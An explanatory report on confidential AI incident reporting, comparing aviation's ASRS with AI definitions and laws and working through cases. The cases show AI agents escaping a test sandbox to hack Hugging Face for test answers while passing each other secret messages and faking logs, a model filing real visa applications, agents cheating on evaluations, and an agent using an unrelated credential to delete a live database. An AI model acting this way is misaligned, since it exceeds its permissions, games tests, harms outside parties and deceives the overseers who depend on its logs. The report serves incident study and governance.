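# Confidential AI Incident Reporting and Information Sharing: Proposals and Early Systems

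## What confidential incident reporting is

In confidential incident reporting, people tell an outside body about something that went wrong, or nearly did, and that body keeps their identity from employers, regulators and the public. American aviation has had such a system since 1976. Think tanks, companies and government agencies have proposed similar systems for artificial intelligence, and a few early versions exist.

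An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have led to an incident but did not. A flaw is a weakness in an AI system that could contribute to an incident, even if nothing has happened yet. Some bodies define these terms differently, and several count near misses as incidents. The custodian is whoever receives and holds the reports.

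### What a report is for

An incident report describes what happened so that people who were not there can act on it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish two aims. The first is learning, in which developers, operators and regulators find out how a failure happened and change their products or procedures. The second is accountability, in which someone answers for the harm, for instance by paying a fine. These aims conflict, because a person who expects a fine for admitting an error has a good reason to keep quiet. Wei and Heim note that systems pursuing both are rare.

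Confidential reporting belongs to the first aim. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared existing templates and found that, even for this aim, people disagree about what an AI report should contain. A report that has to support an analysis of causes needs a lot of technical detail, while one that only flags a case for investigators can be short. Reports can also reveal patterns, such as a type of model that is repeatedly involved in accidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that reporting is practical for governments because a regulator that receives reports does not have to specify in advance which harms to watch for.

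### How it differs from other channels

Public databases collect accounts of AI failures and let anyone read them. The best known are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers contribute, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Neither needs the company involved to cooperate, and most of the material they collect is already public.

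Mandatory notices go to a government body, as the law requires. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident". Developers have 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act sets limits of two, ten or 15 days, depending on the harm. Such duties are uncommon. In the conference version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2026) list only China, the EU, California and South Korea as having mandates for general-purpose AI in November 2025. Other companies may also learn nothing from the notices, because neither the European nor the Californian law obliges the authorities to publish what they receive, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification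 Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

Whistleblower lines exist mainly to expose violations of laws or other rules. Wei and Heim exclude them from their study because much of what these lines receive is unrelated to incidents. Whistleblowers also usually accuse someone else, while a person filing a confidential safety report may well be describing their own mistake.

In computer security, a vulnerability report tells a vendor about a software weakness that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has done so. The vendor can often fix the weakness with a patch, and spreading the details before then is risky. Wei and Heim argue that AI safety failures, by contrast, are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself, and that other developers can learn from them only if they hear about them.

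### The aviation model

NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* traces the American Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to two incidents in 1974. On 1 December, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington through cloud when it descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place. The crew told United's new internal reporting programme, and the airline warned its own pilots but had no means of warning other airlines.

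NASA receives the reports, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and funds the system. The FAA recognised that pilots would not trust a reporting scheme run by the agency that punishes them. The pilots' union had told the FAA this, according to an account published by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. NASA had no power to punish anyone. It also bars the system's analysts from working for the FAA or the airlines while they work on the system.

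A pilot who wants to report fills in a form describing the event, with a strip for their name and contact details. NASA staff first check for reports of crimes and accidents, which the system does not protect, and pass them to the authorities with the names attached. For other reports, an analyst can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. Staff also delete anything else in the report that might identify the pilot or another person involved, a step known as de-identification.

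The returned strip also serves as proof that the pilot reported. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular, the FAA promises not to seek the reports from NASA. It also promises not to use them in enforcement, except for crimes and accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot can prove that they reported within ten days. This kind of promise is called a safe harbour. This one is fairly narrow, because the violation must be inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have a clean record for the previous five years.

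NASA then shares what it has learned by alerting the FAA and the industry to urgent hazards, searching its database on request, and publishing a monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*, which went to more than 80,000 pilots, controllers and others in the early 2000s. Wei and Heim put the total number of reports at over two million. NASA (2021) sums up the principles as voluntary participation, confidentiality, independence and no punishment. The agency also concedes that voluntary reports are not a representative sample. They can show how a type of error happens but are a poor guide to how often.

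ASRS reports begin as confidential and end up close to anonymous. The custodian of a confidential report knows who wrote it but does not tell others, whereas even the custodian does not know who wrote an anonymous one. Anonymity gives more protection against a leak, but nobody can ask the author questions, and Wei and Heim warn that anonymous reports may be less reliable. NASA can ask questions before it returns the strip that identifies the reporter, and afterwards it has no name to leak. Deleting names may hide less in AI, where a few companies build the leading systems.

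### Why its advocates want this for AI

Public knowledge of AI failures comes mostly from the news. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database send in an article they came across about an incident, and the OECD uses language models to sort clusters of news articles for its monitor. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the database held 1,460 incidents, and the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", the OECD's term for events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

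Mengesha and colleagues compare the route into such a database to a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and make a record that survives. The record has to reach a person who will report it, the database has to pick up that report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. A shocking chatbot answer that goes viral passes every stage, but harm from a credit-scoring model that marks down residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably does not. By the same reasoning, a near miss inside a company will often stop at disclosure, because the engineers may know about it but nobody outside the company does.

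Researchers who rely on these databases keep running into this limit. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that deceive their users or developers, needed a new method, partly because journalists are unlikely to cover technical incidents in which nobody dies. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies the responses described in 9,705 news articles, and acknowledges that this is not a full record of the repairs organisations make privately. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Developers keep internal records, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) observes that outsiders cannot analyse them.

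If AI resembles other fields, near misses are the largest group of unrecorded incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody has established the ratio for AI, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. In *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, Shrishak (2023) argued for the aviation approach because a near miss shows how someone prevented an incident, whereas cataloguing media reports does not prevent incidents.

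Companies that monitor their systems automatically still need to ask people about incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Seven questions to ask of any design

Proposals for AI incident reporting systems are hard to compare because many leave out basic details. Wei and Heim reviewed 30 articles that proposed or discussed such systems. Twenty-one did not address the reporter's anonymity, and 18 did not specify whether reporting would be mandatory. Only three covered all seven dimensions that Wei and Heim consider necessary to describe a system.

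| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Users, members of the public, third parties, employees, companies or governments report; a company, a private database, an industry group or a government agency receives |
| Type of event | Safety (harm to people, property or the environment), rights (violations of legal, civil or human rights) or security (an outsider exploits the system) |
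| How far the risk materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

Wei and Heim define a hazard as a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm. A hazard becomes a situation once the system is in a setting where the harm could occur, and they class both as flaws. They use "incident" for both near misses and harm events, and they class de-identified reports as anonymous even if the custodian once knew who wrote them. They also distinguish reporting, in which information goes one way to a body with some responsibility for oversight, from sharing, in which organisations exchange information with one another.

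To find out which choices work together, they studied older, safety-critical industries. They started with 22 and kept nine with well-documented public information and more than one kind of reporter: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They then classified individual systems in seven of these industries along the seven dimensions. They left out workplace safety and healthcare because individual employers and hospitals handle much of the reporting there.

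Wei and Heim's findings suggest that the United States would need several systems. Mandatory reports of severe harm usually go to a regulator, and they think a short early notice, which the company completes later, may suit AI. The threshold for reporting has to be precise. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw consumer complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1%. Voluntary channels would accept reports of the flaws and near misses that mandates leave out, from many kinds of reporter and without punishing them. A body that does not regulate may find it easier to win reporters' trust. The systems also need to be coordinated. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them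 duplicates.

Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would transfer to AI. NASA runs a copy of it for the railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information, their products cause harm in many sectors at once, and their staff have almost no unions of the kind that helped to run other aviation programmes. Wei and Heim also write that the model "has not succeeded elsewhere", but one railway scheme is weak evidence for such a broad claim. NASA describes imitators around the world, though these are also in aviation, so the railway case is probably more relevant to AI. Wei and Heim did not compare the costs and benefits of incident reporting with those of other safety measures.

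### One near miss, worked through

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to maintain its computer systems. One night the agent, told to delete old test data, mistakes the live appointments database for test data and issues a command to delete it. The command fails because the agent's password expired an hour earlier. The next morning, an engineer at the firm that supplies the agent finds the failed command in the logs.

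The agent's tendency to confuse live data with test data is a hazard. It became a situation when the hospital gave the agent access to the live database. The failed command is a near miss, and only luck prevented anything worse. If the deletion had gone through and patients had missed treatment, it would have been a harm event.

This is a safety matter because it endangered patients and no outsider interfered. If an outsider had tricked the agent into issuing the command, it would also have been a security matter. Reporting it is voluntary, because the AI Act's reporting duty mainly covers harm that has already occurred, and SB 53 applies only to frontier developers and a short list of serious events.

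The engineer wants other suppliers to learn from the incident and check what their agents can delete. That goal suggests that an employee should report to a custodian who cannot fine the firm. The report should be confidential at first, because the custodian's analyst will want to ask the engineer whether the agent was supposed to request approval before deleting anything. The analyst then removes the names of the engineer, the supplier and the hospital group. The custodian sends a warning to other suppliers, and no audit or penalty follows.

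If the goal were accountability, most of these answers would change. The supplier would have to report to a regulator under its own name, and the regulator could investigate and order changes. The hospital group might prefer that. But the engineer would know that her account could get her employer penalized, so she would have less reason to mention a command that never worked.

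## Which AI events should be reported

A reporting scheme must define which events it covers. A narrow definition leaves the custodian with few reports to learn from, while a broad one makes companies spend time on trivial reports and may leave important ones unread. The definitions in use in 2026 differ mainly in whether harm must have occurred. California, New York and Illinois mostly require a report only after someone has died or been injured. The OECD also has a term for events that could have caused harm, and three US agencies define an incident by whether an AI agent exceeded its limits, even if it harmed nobody.

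### The OECD's terms

The OECD published its definitions in May 2024, after comparing more than 30 laws, standards and other frameworks. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

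- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

In this list, harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes an organisation's financial losses and damage to its reputation. Incidents can also result from deliberate misuse or occur during development, for example if a company infringes copyright while training a model.

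A serious incident involves more severe harm of the same kinds: a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of the same rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what is serious and add that several small incidents can amount to a serious one.

The OECD defines a hazard in the same way as an incident, except that the harm has not occurred and the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. They also count elements of a system's design, training and operating context, which makes "hazard" the nearest OECD equivalent of "flaw". In the hospital example, the OECD's term would cover both the agent's tendency to confuse live data with test data and the failed command to delete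 the appointments database. Wei and Heim would call only the tendency a hazard.

A custodian has practical reasons to separate flaws from near misses. A near miss happened at a particular time, and someone can describe what prevented harm. A flaw may be present in every copy of a model without ever causing harm or a near miss, and an outside researcher may find it.

### Control incidents

In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices for organisations that train and test AI agents. It includes a different kind of definition, for an "SI control incident". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for the most advanced AI.

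A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these limits to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. Incidents during development, evaluation or ordinary use all count, even if they affect no one outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The agencies have not yet decided how to score severity, so "significant" is open to interpretation.

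A control near-miss is one step further from harm than the OECD's near miss. An agent that tries to leave a closed test environment and fails has caused a control near-miss. If the agent gets out but damages nothing, it has probably caused a control incident, although under the OECD's definitions the event is still only a hazard.

The agencies exclude actions caused by an adversary. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads (prompt injection), or secretly train a model to misbehave when it receives a certain signal. The agencies treat what the agent then does as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. This follows from their distinction between control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, and cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An event can be both, as when an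 agent breaks into another company's computers without instruction. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without compromising any computer.

Hoefer (2026) defends the exclusion in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. He writes that an agent tricked by a person and an agent that crosses a boundary by itself may produce similar headlines, but only in the first case was somebody trying to make the system misbehave. The remedies probably differ too, because security teams already know a good deal about attackers and much less about agents that exceed their instructions unprompted.

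However, the exclusion is hard for outsiders to apply. A company attacked by an agent usually cannot tell whether a person directed the agent. The operator has the instructions and logs, so the company may need the operator's report to find out.

### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, in full *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

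- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

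A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

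New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois also allows 72 hours (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both states share California's 24-hour limit for imminent danger. The New York law and most provisions of the Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026, take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

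The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the deadline as "without undue delay". The Act's deadlines of two, 10 and 15 days come from its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU's definition of a serious incident closely resembles the OECD's, which Perset and Aranda aligned with a draft of the Act. One difference is that the EU's definition includes any infringement of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, whereas the OECD's requires the infringement to be serious.

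A bill drafted in the US House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further than state laws. It also uses the term "critical safety incident", but three of its four categories require no harm, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Developers would have to report loss of control of a model within 72 hours, even if it caused no harm.

### The Hugging Face breach

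On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents, which it had been testing.

Arnold and Llerena describe the test as measuring how well agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the evaluation.

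The breach was an incident under the OECD's definition because it imposed costs on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Nobody has reported harm severe enough to make it clearly a serious incident. It was also a control incident because OpenAI had told the agents to hack only inside the test. For Hugging Face, it was a cybersecurity incident too.

The breach fits the state laws less well. Three of the four categories require kinds of harm that did not occur, which leaves deception, and Arnold and Llerena consider each element of that category. Going outside the test to steal the answers might count as deceiving OpenAI, or the agents might simply have used every means available. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because this one was designed to measure hacking skills, not to elicit deception. The hardest element to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic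 risk", because the breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

California officials concluded that the company did not have to report the breach. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. In late August the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but not that they posed a catastrophic risk.

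OpenAI notified the EU of the breach, but whether it had to is disputed. Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach was a serious incident under the AI Act, since it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but are not binding.

### The visa applications

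Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer writes that when the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed one incomplete application for a non-immigrant visa in May 2026 and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

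Anthropic discovered the applications in late September, along with other unintended actions by its models. It told the State Department on 8 October, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The next day it published a report on several of the incidents. The report gave details of only one of the government agencies involved, the Philadelphia police, who had received a false homicide tip from one of its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) says the company has since changed how it evaluates models.

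The applications caused no known harm, so under the OECD's definitions they were a hazard, specifically a near miss. Hoefer thinks they look very much like a control incident in the US agencies' sense, because the model left its practice environment and entered a live government process without being instructed to. The agencies' examples include unauthorised interactions with external parties. A sceptic could reply that 20 incomplete forms were not "significant".

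| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | No known harm |
| OECD serious incident | Probably not | No |
| OECD hazard | Became an incident | Yes |
| Flaw | An event, but it exposed flaws | Events, but they exposed a flaw |
| Near miss (an event that could have led to harm) | No, harm occurred | Yes |
| US control incident | Yes | Probably |
| US control near-miss | No, it went further | Only if the actions were not "significant" |
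| Critical safety incident (California; New York and Illinois from 2027) | No, according to California officials | No |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Disputed | Probably not |

The visa case is a near miss under one set of definitions and an incident under another. If a custodian combined reports from organisations using both sets, it would count similar events differently unless it reclassified them.

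Deadlines would also have worked differently in the two cases. Under the state laws, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it occurred. Anthropic's first application was submitted four months before the company noticed. If the applications had qualified as a critical safety incident, notifying the authorities on 8 October would probably have met California's 15-day limit but missed a 72-hour one. Neither limit would have led to a report during the summer, because nobody at the company knew about the applications then.

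### The European Commission's inquiry

Accounts of the EU's response differ. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 14 October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation of Anthropic concerned earlier tests in which a model gained access to three organisations, not the visa applications. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that the office had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

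A Commission spokesperson, however, told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had been gathering information since October but had not announced a formal investigation by that date. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. If the Commission opens an investigation and finds that a company broke the rules, it can fine the company up to 3% of its annual sales.

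The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. The Act exempts research, and lawyers argue that this exemption includes such tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because lawmakers designed the Act around products that companies place on the market.

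Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act after its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If the exemption covers testing, the company may have had no duty to report this. An agent that escapes during a test could then harm an outside organisation without triggering any report to the EU.

### Should near misses count?

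None of the three state laws requires developers to report near misses in general, although the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends including them. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to receive some reports before harm occurs. The argument has three premises:

1. Near misses are more common than incidents, so they give a custodian more to learn from.
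2. Near misses and incidents have the same causes, so removing the causes of one prevents the other.
3. Near misses create less liability, so companies and their staff are more willing to report them.

The evidence that near misses outnumber incidents comes from other fields. Near misses matter most where accidents are rare and severe. Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies report only mass deaths or enormous damage, the government and the public will already know about them.

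The same abundance could also produce too many reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that no networked environment is completely secure, so a duty to report every escape could generate many reports. Agents also misbehave constantly in minor ways. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and a single evaluation can involve hundreds of agents. If every attempt counted as a near miss, one test could produce more reports than a small agency could read.

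Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to keep the number of reports manageable. Companies could report most events periodically, in aggregated form, and send urgent notices only about the most severe. A regulator with the power to revise the rules could stop requiring reports of a type of event once people understood it well. Aggregation seems to suit repeated, similar events, but it removes the detail that makes an unusual near miss worth studying, so a custodian would still want a full account of the first case of each kind.

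Vagueness is a harder problem, because almost any malfunction could have led to harm if enough else had gone wrong. The OECD's "could plausibly" and the agencies' "reasonably foreseeable" both let a company decide that an embarrassing event does not qualify. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that no standards exist for AI incidents and that transparency efforts will be unreliable until someone develops them.

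But rules that require harm or deception are not always clearer. The Hugging Face breach caused harm, yet lawyers could not say whether it fit the deception category. Arnold and Llerena object that companies must settle such questions before they report, although often only the report would provide the information they need. A rule could instead name events that a company can observe, such as an agent reaching an outside system that its operator had not authorised. Both the breach and the visa applications would meet that test. Vague boundaries also matter less in a voluntary scheme, where nobody faces a penalty for misjudging them.

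Near misses and accidents can share causes. In the best-known example, from aviation, the error behind the crash of TWA Flight 514 had already caused a near miss at United Airlines. Hoefer applies this idea to AI, arguing that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once.

The premise may hold for only some AI accidents. People often notice near misses because a safeguard worked, so a collection of them will overrepresent the failures that safeguards already catch. A model that conceals its actions well might cause a disaster after few near misses that anyone noticed. Arnold and Llerena themselves consider the Hugging Face breach far removed from an event that kills many people, which suggests caution about treating every sandbox escape as a small version of a catastrophe.

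Hoefer replies that a body of reports would help test the premise by showing which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. The two cases above offer some support for the premise. In both, agents could not finish a task within their test environment and went outside it to finish. In one case an agent submitted unwanted forms and in the other agents broke into a company, but a developer could look for the same tendency in both. Two cases cannot establish how often this happens.

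They also show that no rule can make a developer report an incident it hasn't discovered. Anthropic's model filed its first visa application in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach became public, but Anthropic did not discover it until September. OpenAI had an earlier warning. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, the month of the RubyGems event. A prompt report might have led OpenAI or another developer to tighten its tests, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

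Fear of liability gives a company less reason to hide a near miss than an accident, because nobody can claim compensation for harm that didn't happen. But reporting a near miss still carries legal risk. Hoefer notes that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor later. If an accident follows, the near miss can become evidence that the company ignored a warning.

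Regulators can also act when no one has been harmed. Bloomberg's sources said that the EU might treat the summer's breaches as failures of risk assessment. Such a case would not depend on how much damage the agents did. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and its other incidents, the White House publicly described "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems and demanded that the company help those affected. Other developers may have concluded that reporting a harmless event can hurt the company that reports it.

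Supporters of near-miss reporting answer that the law can reduce this risk. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies anonymise and combine reports, so that nobody suffers for looking for problems. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours. Without some such protection, companies may find it safer not to record near misses, even if these carry less liability than accidents.

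## Common formats for AI incident reports

A common format for incident reports is a shared list of questions, often with a fixed set of answers. If every custodian uses a different form, people may have to describe one incident several times, and similar cases are hard to count across countries. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published a format for mandatory reporting, and the OECD published one for governments shortly afterward, in early 2025. FLARE-AI, software released in 2026, turns a person's answers into a report that computers can read.

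### The OECD's 29 criteria

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, list 29 criteria for describing an AI incident or hazard. All three worked at the OECD, and a group of outside experts discussed their drafts at four meetings in 2024. Its co-chairs came from the European Commission, NIST, the US AI Safety Institute and the Jožef Stefan Institute, a Slovenian research centre. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of governments working through the OECD, approved the paper on 13 December 2024.

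Perset and colleagues found 88 possible criteria in four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incidents monitor, its scheme for classifying AI systems, and its portal for product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources, such as the country and the people affected. They then added 19 that covered important missing details, such as who submitted the report and what the AI system was doing. The resulting 29 criteria lean towards information that databases of news stories and recalls already recorded.

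| Group | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; submitter; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; organisations that developed or deployed it |
| Harm details | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; relevant OECD principles for AI |
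| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | None | Link to training data |
| AI model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | None | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other | None | Actions taken; steps to reproduce; additional information |

Submitters write some answers freely and choose others from lists. The severity options, from lowest to highest, are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Submitters can tick any of six options to describe the AI system's link to the incident: direct cause, contributing factor, failure of the system to act, overreliance or misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law.

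The mandatory criteria do not include a date, a country or the name of the AI system. Making the system's name optional helps people who know that a company's software harmed them but don't know which model it used, though a report that names no system cannot be used to warn that system's other users. The form does require information about the submitter, including their role, email address and affiliation, so a country that wanted anonymous reports would have to change it.

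Countries may adapt the format. Perset and colleagues define the data in a report, not the web page where people enter it. They expect some authorities to make more criteria mandatory, but do not discuss making fewer mandatory. The format can be used in voluntary or mandatory schemes and is meant to complement national rules, not replace them. Each country decides how to respond to the reports it receives. The more countries change the format, the harder their data will be to compare, although Perset and colleagues argue that the differences would show how countries perceive incidents.

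### Filling in the form for a deleted database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, where developers test changes before using them, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and wiped the live data and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

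The table below fills in the main criteria. The severity, harm types, affected groups and tasks come from the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incidents monitor. The other answers follow from Crane's and Railway's accounts.

| Criterion | Answer |
|---|---|
| Title (mandatory) | AI coding agent deletes PocketOS's live database and backups |
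| Description (mandatory) | As above |
| How the AI system relates to the incident (mandatory) | Direct cause; arguably also human error, because of how people had set up access |
| Submitter (mandatory) | Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS and user of the AI system |
| Supporting material (mandatory) | Posts by Crane and Railway |
| Severity (mandatory) | Incident |
| Type of harm (mandatory) | Economic or property; reputational |
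| Date | 24 April 2026 |
| System and version | Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Organisations | Anthropic and Cursor (developers); PocketOS (deployer) |
| Who was affected | Businesses; consumers |
| Industry | Software for vehicle rental |
| Task | Content generation; goal-driven organisation |
| Level of autonomy | High, because nobody approved the deletion |
| Actions taken | Railway recovered the data and made such deletions reversible for 48 hours |

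Even simple fields can contain errors. The monitor's entry lists real estate among the industries, perhaps because of the word "rental". A news article in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday. A custodian who could contact Crane would settle both points quickly.

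Reports also go out of date. The monitor's entry, dated 27 April, mentions "significant data loss", and Crane wrote that his latest usable backup was three months old. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway later reported that the company had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back. The OECD's format can record the recovery under "actions taken", but it has no field for the date of the last update.

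### What the form leaves out for an AI agent

The completed form shows that an agent deleted a database, but not how it was able to. Crane explains that the agent searched for an API token, a digital key that lets software give commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. Railway did not limit what each token could do, so this one could also delete live data. None of the 29 criteria covers an agent's permissions or where it got its credentials.

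The form also has no field for the tools an agent used. This agent sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service, without a confirmation step. Abdelwahab writes that people who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat would need to know about that difference.

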